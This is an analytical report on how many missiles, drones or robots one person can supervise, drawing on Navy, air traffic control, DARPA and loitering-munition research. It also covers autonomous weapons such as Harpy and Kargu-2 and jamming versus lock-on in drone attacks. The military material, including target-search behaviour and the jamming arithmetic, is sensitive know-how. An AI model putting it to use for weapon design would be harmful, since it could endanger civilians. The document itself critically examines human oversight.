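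The participants hit nearly all the targets in every condition, even with 16 munitions under manual control. The software mostly improved the timing. With 16 munitions, the strikes were about three times as spread out in time under manual control as with the software. Participants also reported a much heavier workload under manual control, 51 out of 100 compared with 21. Planning by hand for 16 munitions took 105 seconds on average, or less than seven seconds per munition, apparently counting from the selection of the first target to authorisation.

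In seven seconds a person can match a vehicle to a picture on a poster, but can hardly find out who is inside. The participants were still confident, with an average rating of 4.75 out of 5. Their confidence was justified in this simulation, as there were only two false alarms across all 12 men, too few for Carretta and colleagues to analyse. The experiment is good evidence that people can assign 16 munitions to recognisable targets, but it gives almost no information about how many false declarations a person would stop, and the 22 percent in the example depends entirely on that number.

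## Air traffic controllers and missile controllers compared

In simulations, one person managed about 12 Tomahawks or eight search munitions, but only one to five reusable drones. Air traffic controllers handle numbers closer to the missile figures, and do so every day with real passengers. The two jobs are alike in some ways, though less than one might think from the numbers. The more alike they are, the more a navy could borrow from air traffic control's decades of experience in deciding how many aircraft one controller can safely watch.

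### The 2007 comparison

Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and Mitchell compare the figures in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. For each study, they took the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively and estimated how automated each of the three control loops had been. Level IV is management by consent, level V is management by exception, and at level VI the person has no part in the decision.

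| Vehicles | Motion control | Navigation | Mission management | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no aids | VI | I | I | 1 |
| Small drones, autopilot | VI | IV | I | 2 |
| Small drones, automatic alerts | VI | I | IV | 2 |
| Drones, study by Ruff and colleagues | VI | IV–V | IV | 4 |
| Combat drones, study by Dunlap | VI | IV | IV | 4 |
| Combat drones, study by Cummings and colleagues | VI | IV | III–IV | 5 |
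| Wide-area search munitions | VI | VI | IV–V | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | VI | V | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawks | VI | VI | IV | 12 |

People who had some help with navigation and mainly approved the computer's mission proposals could handle four or five vehicles. They handled eight or more only when the computer navigated unless a person intervened, or navigated with no human involvement.

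Cummings and colleagues give a further reason for the two missile figures. These vehicles fly fast and do not come back, so a person has little time or fuel to do more than set high-level goals. A drone crew can circle a house for an hour, zoom in, discuss what the camera shows and bring the aircraft back. Someone supervising a Tomahawk has far fewer options, and each takes less work. The figures are therefore high partly because each missile needs so little control. One person could nominally supervise a thousand fire-and-forget missiles, because they would need no control after launch.

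Speed is probably not the main reason, however. An airliner cruises about as fast as a Tomahawk, and a Tomahawk can have well over an hour of flight ahead of it after launch. In all three cases with the highest figures, someone or something other than the controller does the flying and most of the navigating. In an airliner, the crew does this. Cummings and colleagues rate motion control in the air traffic study at level VI, which is fair from the controller's point of view but counts the pilots as automation.

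The figures of 11 and 12 also describe different work. The Tomahawk operators worked only on the mission, not on navigation. Air traffic controllers work mainly on navigation. The table has no mission rating for them because their job is to keep aircraft safely apart, while airlines and pilots decide where the flights go and why. The two numbers may well be close by coincidence.

Cummings and colleagues had to estimate the levels of automation afterwards, from studies done for other purposes. They do not claim a fixed maximum for any level, since the actual maximum depends on factors such as the system's reliability, the pace of events and the operator's training.

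The "largest number" is also a loose measure. Ruff and colleagues tried no more than four drones, so their figure of four is the most they tested. Dunlap tested four, six and eight, and chose four for the final design. More automation of mission management does not reliably go with more vehicles either. Four of the studies have it at level IV, and their numbers range from two to 12. The search munitions had slightly more automation there than the Tomahawks, but their figure is lower. The table has nine rows, three of them from the same study, so it supports little beyond the general idea that people can handle more vehicles when they have less to do for each one.

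Such numbers can still be used in settings very different from the experiments that produced them. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a US defence intelligence document, relies on air traffic control and drone studies because there is hardly any research on spacecraft control. From these, it suggests a limit of 16 craft for simple tasks.

### The air traffic study

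The figure of 11 comes from an experiment on when a computer should help a controller, which Hilburn, Jorna, Byrne and Parasuraman published in 1997. The controllers used the Descent Advisor, a program that works out the best descent path for an arriving aircraft. It was available either throughout, only in light traffic or only in heavy traffic. Two of the experimenters and Mustapha Mouloua later reported in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999) that physiological measures showed the clearest reduction in workload when the program was available only in heavy traffic.

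In the same volume, Jorna describes how Hilburn's group measured workload in closely related simulations of air traffic. They used heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats), which falls as people work harder, and pupil size, which increases with effort. Both measures showed more workload in heavy traffic and less with automation. The experimenters also made some aircraft fail to acknowledge an instruction, and controllers were better at noticing this when they had the computer's help. But the controllers rated their workload as higher with automation. Jorna suspects they assumed that more tools must mean more work. They may have been partly right, because a controller who remains responsible for the traffic has to check the computer's advice.

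The 1997 experiment compared ways of helping controllers. Unlike the Navy experiment with missiles, it did not keep adding traffic until performance fell, so 11 aircraft is better understood as a number that controllers managed than as the most they could handle. American sectors routinely allow for more.

In another experiment by Hilburn's group, working controllers handled the same airspace under three arrangements. In the first, they directed the aircraft as usual. In the second, pilots chose their own routes and told the controller before manoeuvring. In the third, pilots chose their own routes without telling the controller. In heavy traffic, controllers reported significantly less workload under the third arrangement than under the first. They also said the work was easier when they did not know what the pilots intended than when they did, although measurements of their pupils suggested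 the opposite.

A job feels lighter when there is less to do and less to know, so an operator who reports a comfortable workload may not be in control of anything. This is a problem for any study that uses comfort to decide how many missiles a person can supervise.

### How many aircraft a sector can hold

Air traffic authorities divide the sky into sectors. Kopardekar, who directs NASA's aeronautics research institute, writes in *Enabling Large-scale Beyond Visual Line of Sight Small Drone Operations* that each American sector has one to three controllers, depending on the expected workload. The paper gives the threshold for a sector on the long-distance routes between airports as 18 aircraft, plus or minus three. With 18 aircraft in a sector, there would be six to 18 per controller.

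The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this threshold the Monitor Alert Parameter. Under the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, a forecast that traffic will reach the threshold triggers an alert but does not automatically block traffic. Staff decide how to respond. They look at least one hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. They can also adjust the threshold to allow for storms, turbulence or broken equipment.

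For more than 20 years, the FAA derived the threshold from the average time that aircraft spent in the sector. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) allowed five aircraft if they stayed three minutes, ten for six minutes, 15 for nine minutes and 18 for 11 minutes or more. The logic becomes clearer with a standard result from the study of queues. If traffic is steady, then:

aircraft in the sector = aircraft entering per minute × average minutes in the sector

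If a sector holds ten aircraft and each stays six minutes, a new one enters every 36 seconds on average. Apart from rounding, every row of the table up to 11 minutes gives the same interval. In effect, the rule allowed 36 seconds of work for each flight if a single controller did everything. In larger sectors, the cap of 18 aircraft allowed more time per flight. Where aircraft stayed for 20 minutes, a new one would enter about every 67 seconds.

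The same arithmetic shows that the number of vehicles is a poor measure of the pace of the work. A sector with 12 aircraft that stay seven minutes each receives about 100 new ones an hour. A steady stream that kept 12 Tomahawks in the air, each flying for 110 minutes, would add only six or seven new missiles an hour. Real salvos are not steady, and participants in the Navy experiment also had plenty of retargeting and messages to handle. Even so, a missile controller with 12 missiles and an air traffic controller with 12 aircraft could have very different amounts of time for each one.

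The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that the agency replaced the table because time in the sector did not capture how complex the traffic was or how that complexity changed over the years. The current thresholds start from a workload model, and local staff can adjust them. Kopardekar's 18 matches the top of the old table, so it is probably best taken as a typical figure rather than a rule for every sector.

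EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, also uses more than one number. It counts both the aircraft entering a sector in an hour and those inside it at a given time. Separate thresholds apply to traffic that controllers can sustain and to short peaks. According to *Occupancy Peak Estimation from Sector Geometry*, the staff who manage traffic flow set these thresholds from judgment and experience, and revise them after feedback from controllers. If a forecast exceeds the peak threshold, they consider reducing or rerouting the traffic.

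Good evidence supports this reluctance to rely on a fixed count. Kopardekar and colleagues replayed 72 half-hour traffic samples and collected workload ratings from controllers and supervisors at four American centres. In the best case, the number of aircraft explained 63 percent of the variation in the ratings, while a model based on 52 variables explained 84 percent. In the worst case, the figures were 13 and 32 percent. The other variables included how many aircraft were climbing or descending, how close aircraft were to one another and how many were on converging paths. Eighteen airliners following one another along a route can be less work than a smaller group whose paths cross.

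The number of aircraft predicts workload poorly even among controllers doing the same job with similar equipment, so it is unlikely to predict much about people controlling missiles. A navy would learn more by using the same method to measure what makes a strike hard to supervise, such as how many missiles are close to their last moment to divert. It could then set a different limit for each operation.

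### Keeping aircraft apart and choosing what to hit

An air traffic controller's main task, keeping aircraft apart, has a clear standard. On American long-distance routes, aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles (9.3 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically. The controller can see on the screen whether two aircraft are about to come too close, and can usually see whether an instruction has solved the problem.

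A missile controller's screen can show that a missile will reach its aimpoint at 07:30, but it cannot show the most important thing, whether the building there is still a barracks. This difference from air traffic control hardly affects the Navy experiment, because its participants did not choose the targets. Their work did resemble air traffic control in that narrow sense, but the resemblance weakens once the controller is expected to judge the target as well.

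The other major difference is that air traffic controllers work through pilots. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio et al., 2019) includes getting pilots to cooperate among a controller's tasks. Talking to pilots takes time, but it also gives a second person the chance to catch a mistaken instruction. A pilot can refuse to descend into a mountain, whereas a Tomahawk that receives an aimpoint update flies straight there, even if there is a hill in the way.

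The check is far from perfect. In Los Angeles in 1991, an airliner landed on top of a commuter aircraft that a controller had told to wait on the runway. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) lists the controller's high workload among the causes. Unlike a missile, though, pilots have their own view of the situation and a strong reason to avoid a crash.

Civil aviation is now testing operations without pilots. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous Flight* (2026) describes a July simulation by Wisk, a company developing pilotless air taxis. One supervisor oversaw three autonomous aircraft while NASA controllers managed the traffic with their existing tools. One simulation does not establish an upper limit, and Wisk may later try more aircraft per supervisor. Still, three is much closer to the figures for reusable drones than to those for missiles, and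 the supervisor did not also have to manage traffic.

Today a pilot under air traffic control generally has to ask before turning, climbing or slowing down, which Kopardekar calls management by permission. He concluded that this could not work for small drones, because the United States has well over two million of them and only about 7,000 conventional aircraft in the air at the busiest times. He proposed management by exception instead, in which drone operators share their plans digitally and resolve most conflicts themselves.

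That same step separates the higher numbers in the 2007 table from the lower ones. It may be quite safe for drones that deliver parcels below 400 feet, but when nobody intervenes, a drone delivers its parcel, whereas a weapon attacks.

### Too many vehicles, or too little to do

Air traffic managers have several ways to keep a controller from being overloaded. They can split a busy sector between two teams, which supervisors decide based on traffic and available staff (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*). They can also delay aircraft on the ground. *Resilient capacity*, published by FABEC, a group of European countries that coordinate their airspace, notes that EUROCONTROL considers about a quarter of this delay necessary to keep the network stable. Aircraft already in the air can usually circle for a while or land somewhere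 else.

Before launch, a navy can limit its controllers' workload much as air traffic managers do, by spacing the missiles out or firing no more than the controllers can handle. But commanders often want missiles to arrive together so that defences have less time to react, and nobody can predict when a mobile launcher will come out of hiding. After launch, controllers soon have fewer options, because a Tomahawk cannot land and can loiter only while its fuel lasts. A second controller could take over half the missiles if one were free and knew enough about the strike.

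Overload also has different consequences in the two jobs. When an air traffic controller neglects two aircraft on crossing paths, they may come dangerously close, but their pilots still have a chance to avoid each other. Missiles that a controller neglects continue to their original targets. This may mean only a missed opportunity if the targets are correct, but if one is wrong, the controller has lost the last chance to prevent the attack.

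Air traffic controllers also know their airspace unusually well. In centres that handle high-altitude traffic, they normally need a separate endorsement for each sector they work in, according to *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident* (Hagl, Hunger and colleagues, 2026). This is expensive and makes it harder to cover staff shortages, but it means that a controller has seen the usual routes and problems many times and can hand over to a colleague who has seen them too. A missile controller may train for years on the equipment and then have to use it over a country and against targets that are completely new to them. A navy could license its controllers and give them regular breaks, but it could not make them as familiar with the area and targets of a future war.

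The two jobs become more alike as air traffic control becomes more automated. Di Flumeri and colleagues tested 14 professional Italian controllers in a simulation of how they might work in a few decades. The computer sent many of the routine instructions to arriving aircraft, and the controllers were to step in only for conflicts or emergencies, which were very rare. Recordings of brain activity and eye movements showed that their vigilance fell during long periods of high automation. When the system responded to falling vigilance by handing some tasks back, the controllers stayed more involved.

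The study was small, but the National Research Council had already noted in 1997 that controllers make errors when they have little to do as well as when they have too much. Handing tasks back to controllers would be harder to arrange for missiles. The system could prompt a controller to confirm that each missile's target file was up to date, which would be more useful than giving the controller a route to adjust by hand. But each check would take time, so a navy that wanted the checks done properly would probably have to assign each controller fewer than 12 missiles.

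## Why one person can supervise only so many vehicles

The number of missiles a controller can handle depends mainly on how long they can leave each one alone and how long it takes to deal with one that needs attention. Engineers have a formula for calculating this number, but an experiment with four simulated drones suggests that the formula overestimates it, because people often fail to notice that a vehicle needs attention.

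### The capacity formula

Robotics researchers first proposed the formula for ground robots. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run by itself before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then takes to put it right. The most vehicles one person can handle is:

capacity = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a vehicle can run for 11 minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's time. During those 11 minutes the operator can attend to 11 other vehicles, so the capacity is 12. But an operator with 12 vehicles is always busy and can never stop to look over the map. If the operator is to be busy at most 70 percent of the time, the threshold from the Navy's missile experiment, they can work for 8.4 of every 12 minutes, which is enough for eight vehicles.

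The formula also assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and that two problems never come up at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added wait time (WT), during which a vehicle needs attention and doesn't get it:

capacity = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

One minute of waiting cuts the capacity from 12 vehicles to 6.5. The table gives other cases, all with a neglect time of 11 minutes.

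| Interaction time | Wait time | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None | 12 |
| 30 seconds | None | 23 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 6.5 |
| 30 seconds | 1 minute | 8.3 |
| 5 minutes | None | 3.2 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 2.8 |

If vehicles never have to wait for the operator's attention, software that halves the interaction time almost doubles the number one person can supervise, from 12 to 23. If they wait a minute, the same software adds fewer than two vehicles. Faster controls therefore don't much help an operator who is slow to notice problems.

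The revised formula treats waiting as time the operator has used. That is reasonable when the operator has missed a problem and is doing nothing, because those minutes are lost, but less reasonable when a vehicle is waiting in a queue, because the operator is then working on another vehicle and the formula counts the same minutes twice. Waits also grow with the number of vehicles, so a wait measured with four vehicles is probably too short for 12. Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula to give a rough upper limit, and it seems unwise to use it for anything more exact.

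### The four-drone experiment

Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, mostly officer cadets and serving officers, on a simulated mission against enemy air defences. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each supervised four drones that flew themselves, with targets and routes loaded before takeoff. Participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat on the route, and could ask for a later strike time. They also answered questions from a simulated superior.

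Participants used one of four versions of the software, with three people on each:

- The manual version listed the schedule in a table.
- The passive version showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
- The active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested changes to spread out the work.
- The superactive version used management by exception. It armed and fired each drone's weapons when the rules of engagement allowed, unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

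After at least 90 minutes of training, each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

Interactions took 81.5 seconds on average, from selecting a drone with a problem to sending it a solution. Drones waited an average of 35.0 seconds while the participant dealt with another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the participant had not noticed a problem. Typically, the participant forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a defended area. It is not clear whether these averages are for one delay or for a whole session, but unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones.

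Participants may have spent some of that time thinking. The experimenters relied on mouse clicks and time stamps, and recorded a problem as unnoticed if the participant was not acting on it or on anything else. Someone who studied the map for a minute before touching the mouse could therefore have been recorded as not noticing the problem.

The active version was supposed to help people prepare for busy periods, but its users became absorbed in improving the schedule while the drones waited. Each of the computer's suggestions solved one conflict but sometimes created another, so there was usually something left to fix. In the busier sessions, these participants did not effectively control even their four drones.

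When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier sessions into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. It fell by 36 percent even with the superactive version, which had the most automation. Reductions in that range would cut the 12 vehicles in the earlier example to between about four and eight.

With three people on each version, one unusually slow or distracted participant could have changed these percentages substantially, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so participants had less time to think than they would in a real strike. Nobody supervised more than four drones, so the experiment did not test the predicted capacities. The finding that people overlook problems is more convincing than any of the percentages.

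The superactive result also needs some care, because the capacity formula would rate an inattentive participant as efficient. In the other versions, a participant who forgot to fire left a drone waiting, which lowered the predicted capacity. In the superactive version the drone fired anyway, so a participant who never looked at the veto boxes would have caused no delay. A navy that used the formula to choose software for its missile controllers might choose the version in which people checked the least.

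### What better displays can do

Experienced operators with better displays can watch many more than four drones. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, five experienced military operators checked whether the aircraft's engines, communications and other systems were working. At first they compared numbers on a screen with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and monitoring five aircraft exhausted them in under an hour. The researchers then added automatic warnings and put all the aircraft on one screen, which cut the time per aircraft to two minutes and let operators handle ten. Simpler indicators raised that number to between 15 and 17.

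The researchers next added graphs showing how each reading had changed. Operators could then usually find the cause of a fault in under five minutes, compared with 13 before. But the number of aircraft each operator could manage fell to ten, because they spent more time using the graphs to investigate faults and had less time for other aircraft.

Controlling the mission was much harder than checking the aircraft's health. Ten operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven quit before the end, although each scenario lasted only four minutes. In a later test, operators with better tools used three drones to watch a single building and missed about 3 percent of the vehicles going in or out. Operators with four drones felt lost, and some ignored the fourth. The researchers' limit of three therefore applies to people with good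 tools and a fairly simple job.

One study found that adding operators has drawbacks. Three operators with one drone each missed fewer vehicles than one operator with three drones, but they took 13 minutes to settle into the task instead of three and a half. The three operators also reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the single operator.

Supervising several vehicles is hard partly because an operator who switches to another vehicle has to work out what is happening with it. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that this reorientation took up some of the interaction time, but they could not measure it separately. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson provide some evidence that it matters in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*. In their NASA study, pilots each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones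 and had to reroute two or four of them when part of the airspace closed. The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped to predict every kind of workload the researchers modelled. That time includes both reorienting and planning the route, so the study doesn't show how much each contributes.

The 12 delivery drones are weak evidence that one person can control 12 vehicles, because only a few needed attention at any time. A missile controller might also have only a few missiles to attend to, then suddenly have to redirect eight at once. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied sudden changes of this sort in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 drones, and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. People were less accurate after the group had suddenly grown by eight or more. After it had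 shrunk slightly, the task still felt harder than it did to people who had watched the smaller number all along.

Spotting a missing dot is very different from supervising weapons, and Hunt and colleagues point out that computers can do most such monitoring. They also say the limit varies too much with the task and the controls to set a universal number.

### One commander and 100 robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested far larger groups of small drones and ground robots in mock towns during its OFFSET programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report that one commander completed missions with 100 robots, but the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold.

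Julie Adams explains in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the commander chose from a set of "plays", like a quarterback in American football, adjusted the play slightly, and sent it to a group of robots instead of driving them. The commander's workload rose while they prepared a play and dropped once the robots had it.

The capacity formula assumes that each vehicle needs its own share of attention, but one order can direct a whole group. If a commander takes a minute to give one order to 50 robots, each robot has used 1.2 seconds of the commander's time. With a neglect time of 11 minutes, the formula would give a capacity of 551. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) found, in a survey of earlier research, that workload can stay constant as a group grows if the operator commands the group instead of its members.

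The robots also had to solve routine problems by themselves. A small drone's battery lasts about 20 minutes, so in a three-hour mission, 100 drones would need about five replacements a minute. Software arranged these swaps, which would otherwise have taken nearly all of the commander's time.

So newer automation does raise the limit, at least for this kind of work, but the commanders were still overloaded at times. Adams says that these periods lasted three to five minutes, usually when something was going wrong, such as very strong wind, and that the commanders never felt unable to continue. A few minutes of overload may not matter much in a three-hour search, but they would matter to a missile controller. In the earlier example of the mobile launcher, the controller had only four minutes to divert missile D.

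Counting only the operator also leaves out many of the people involved. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, which brought 274 robots to the final exercise. One operator sent the orders, but a commander decided what to do, an engineer monitored the robots' condition, and a field operations officer and eight or nine helpers handled the robots and watched for accidents. The team had about an hour to prepare each mission, after which the operator could send out all the available robots with just 14 marks on a map.

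Telling friend from enemy was very easy in these trials because printed codes stood in for people, bombs and other objects, and each code labeled its object as hostile, friendly or harmless. The robots read most of the codes with their cameras, without help. To deal with a threat, the operator could draw a mark on the map, and the software chose the threat closest to it. This is harmless when the weapons are imaginary and every threat is labeled, but in a real town the software might mistake a man carrying a pipe for a threat and choose him because he was closest to the mark.

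The Northrop Grumman team also spent most of its time on surveillance, because its ground robots could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings. OFFSET therefore provides almost no evidence that one person can judge 100 attacks, although it is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots.

### Rules and trials since 2025

Delivery companies would like one employee to supervise many drones, but existing American rules for small commercial drones prohibit one person from operating several at once without special approval. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), which a group of universities wrote for the FAA, reviewed about 100 publications on one person controlling multiple vehicles. The studies covered groups of two to 20 vehicles. Most were simulations, very few measured safety (for example, by counting collisions), and none flew real vehicles on missions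 like those that companies were planning. The researchers then used computer models to study one supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones, but said that the FAA would need more answers before it could write substantial rules.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drones that fly out of their operators' sight. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, companies would need an operating certificate for riskier operations, and a large fleet can make an operation riskier. The FAA would review each company's plans before certifying it. Certified companies would have to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and a flight coordinator. This approach seems sensible given how much the number of vehicles one person can supervise varies with the task. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rules were still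 under federal review on 3 December 2026.

Armed forces are moving faster. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration in which ten drones flying above a forest sent video to soldiers. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported that the French company Thales had started flight trials of a system that lets one operator control a group of drones. The news site Texty's *Ціла група дронів одночасно* ("A whole group of drones at once", 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces already use group control to carry supplies at the front, and doubled the amount they delivered in a month.

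The Ukrainian case is the most informative of these because it involves real wartime work. But the operator of a supply drone needs to get a load to the right place, and a mistake usually loses only the load or the drone. The case does not show that the same operator could supervise as many drones if each one carried a warhead and needed a decision about whether to attack.

### Directing a group and judging each attack

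For larger teams, *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering and operations, suggests giving people only the tasks that need them. The aircraft would handle their own movement and coordination, while a person would set the mission's aims and limits, deal with exceptions and give authorisation. This makes a large team easier to direct, but the number of attacks to authorise still grows with the size of the team, as it did with the search munitions.

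If 100 weapons were due to strike 100 different targets within an hour, one operator working at the 70 percent ceiling would have about 25 seconds for each target. If each check took five minutes, as in the earlier missile example, the work would take 12 people. One commander could still direct all 100 weapons, but other people would have to judge most of the targets. Giving each checker a separate list of targets would probably avoid much of the duplication seen in the three-drone test.

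Software could shorten the checks by comparing each target file with the latest satellite image and warning the operator of changes, such as a new playground next to the target building. This would save time and leave the decision with the operator, but the operator might come to trust any target that had no warning.

The capacity formula does not measure whether anyone is doing these checks. It counts a vehicle as needing attention only when its performance drops below a chosen standard, and engineers usually choose standards such as being on course and on time. A missile can meet both while flying towards a building that has become a school. Its neglect time would be very long, which makes the operator's capacity look larger.

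For fixed targets, a navy can avoid much of this problem by doing the checks before launch. One person might then reasonably supervise many missiles in flight, stopping or diverting the few for which new information arrives. The navy can't do these checks before launch for search munitions that choose their own targets.

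## Search munitions that have been used in war

LOCAAS never got beyond testing, but armed forces have used other weapons that find their own targets. The table compares six types by what people decide before launch and what they can change afterwards. The first, an anti-ship Tomahawk, entered service in the 1980s but never sank a ship in combat. The last two are drones used in the war in Ukraine. Drones of one type reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, and drones of the other type attacked the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, when three civilians died.

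| Weapon | What people settle before launch | What the software decides | What people can change after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | An area of sea and a search pattern | Which ship to hit | Nothing |
| Harpy | An area and the types of radar to attack | Which radar to hit, and when | Unclear, but an attack needs no approval |
| Harop | An area | How to fly, and how to follow the chosen target | The target, and whether to attack at all |
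| Piloted drone with lock-on | Roughly where to look | How to follow the target that the pilot marked | Anything, until the link fails |
| Bakhmut drones | A route and an area | Which people and vehicles to hit | Nothing |
| Zaporizhzhia drones | A particular petrol station and a type of object | Which object at the station to hit | Nothing |

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In the 1980s American warships carried an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk with a range of about 460 km. A target at that distance is over the horizon, so the crew had to rely on a position reported by an aircraft, a submarine or some other source. The missile took about half an hour to fly that far. A warship at 30 knots covers about 29 km in that time, so the target could be anywhere in a circle of more than 2,600 square kilometres when the missile arrived. If the report was already an hour old at launch, the circle grew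 to about 22,000 square kilometres.

The missile therefore flew to the area and searched it with a radar in its nose. A radar echo shows where an object on the water is and roughly how big it is. It does not show a ship's nationality, and a tanker can return a stronger echo than a destroyer. The missile also carried a receiver that detected ships' own radar signals, which can help to tell a warship from a merchant ship. But this works only if the warship has its radar on, and a captain who is trying to hide will probably switch it off.

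The danger was that the missile would find a neutral tanker before it found the Soviet cruiser. As with LOCAAS, the risk depended on how many look-alikes were in the search area. There may be few other ships in the middle of an ocean, but there are many in the Mediterranean or the Persian Gulf. A crew could plan the search to avoid known shipping, but nobody could recall the missile after launch.

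The Navy withdrew the missiles in the 1990s and converted many of them to attack targets on land. It did so because it no longer faced a large Soviet fleet and had never had a dependable way of knowing which ships would be in the search area half an hour after launch. How much each reason counted is unclear, but the second would have been a problem in any war with neutral shipping nearby. In the Navy's 2015 test against a moving ship, an outside source tracked the ship throughout, so the missile did not have to search for it.

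### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to attack mobile air defence radars. An attacker usually knows that such a radar is in the area but not exactly where. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey among the buyers. It also reports that IAI now advertises an endurance of nine hours, more than three times the minimum that Scharre and Horowitz calculated for the weapon.

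Radar signals are probably the most distinctive signature that any search munition looks for. Each type of radar has its own frequencies and pulse pattern, which the weapon can compare with a stored list. A lorry does not transmit like an air defence radar, so the Harpy should make far fewer mistakes of the kind that LOCAAS risked.

The signal identifies the radar but does not show whether it is on an empty hill or beside a block of flats, and in nine hours a crew has time to drive from one to the other. The signal also does not show who owns the radar if two countries have bought the same model. The Harpy cannot detect the radar once the crew switches it off.

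The Harop, a related weapon from the same company, has a camera and a data link. The operator watches the video, picks the target and can call off the attack. With the camera, the operator can find targets that do not transmit, such as a launcher or a bunker, and can see an ambulance parked next to a radar. The camera is much less useful for telling whether men standing around a lorry are soldiers, especially at night, when the operator has only an infrared picture.

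Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Bode and Watts caution that outsiders cannot verify when crews operate either weapon manually and when they let it attack by itself. They also say it is unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode, although people often cite it as the standard example of an autonomous weapon.

The dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2, a small loitering quadcopter, shows how hard it is to settle whether a weapon attacked without human control. In March 2021, a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2 to attack militias without human supervision during fighting in Libya a year earlier, according to *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023), an article for the Red Cross's law and policy blog. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission,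 but before the panel's report it had advertised the weapon as having both autonomous and manual modes. If it did have both, inspecting the wreckage would probably not show which one the crew had used.

In a 2014 article for CNAS, Scharre asked why the Harpy had so few imitators, and contrasted it with active protection systems, which fire automatically at rockets about to hit a vehicle and which several countries had built. One likely reason is that a weapon with an operator can do nearly everything a Harpy can, and the operator can make better choices. This depends on the link between the operator and the weapon, which often fails in Ukraine.

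### Jamming and the last stage of flight

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches its video and steers it by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with a stronger signal on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, and an attacking drone flies away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammer. Suppose the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 500 metres from the jammer, and both transmitters have the same power. The jammer's signal at the drone is then stronger by a factor of:

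(10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400

The pilot can use a more powerful transmitter or keep changing frequency, but the jammer's advantage grows as the drone gets closer. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal when the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before impact, when a small steering error can make the drone miss.

One solution is lock-on, in which the pilot marks a tank in the video and software takes over the steering. The software stores what that part of the picture looks like, finds it again in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link then fails, the drone carries on towards the tank. A drone flying at 100 km/h that locks on to a tank from 500 metres away hits it 18 seconds later. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, notes that until now armies have used machine vision on a large scale only after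 an operator had chosen the target.

Search software has to detect whether anything in view belongs to a certain type, which is harder than following one particular object, as lock-on software does, and can go wrong in more ways. A tracker may lose a tank behind a tree and pick up a car that comes out on the other side, but that error occurs near the tank and within seconds of the pilot's decision. Search software can mistake any look-alike in the area for a target. The person who launches a search munition has also made only a general judgment that tanks in the area are fair targets, perhaps before any tank was there.

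Stronger jamming can lead designers to replace lock-on with search. If the jammer works at 5 km instead of 500 metres, the pilot may lose control before there is a target in view to lock on to. The drone can still fly to a bunker's stored coordinates, as a cruise missile does, but to attack vehicles it has to search for them. Doing without a radio also means that the enemy has no transmissions to detect and that one crew can launch many drones without a pilot for each.

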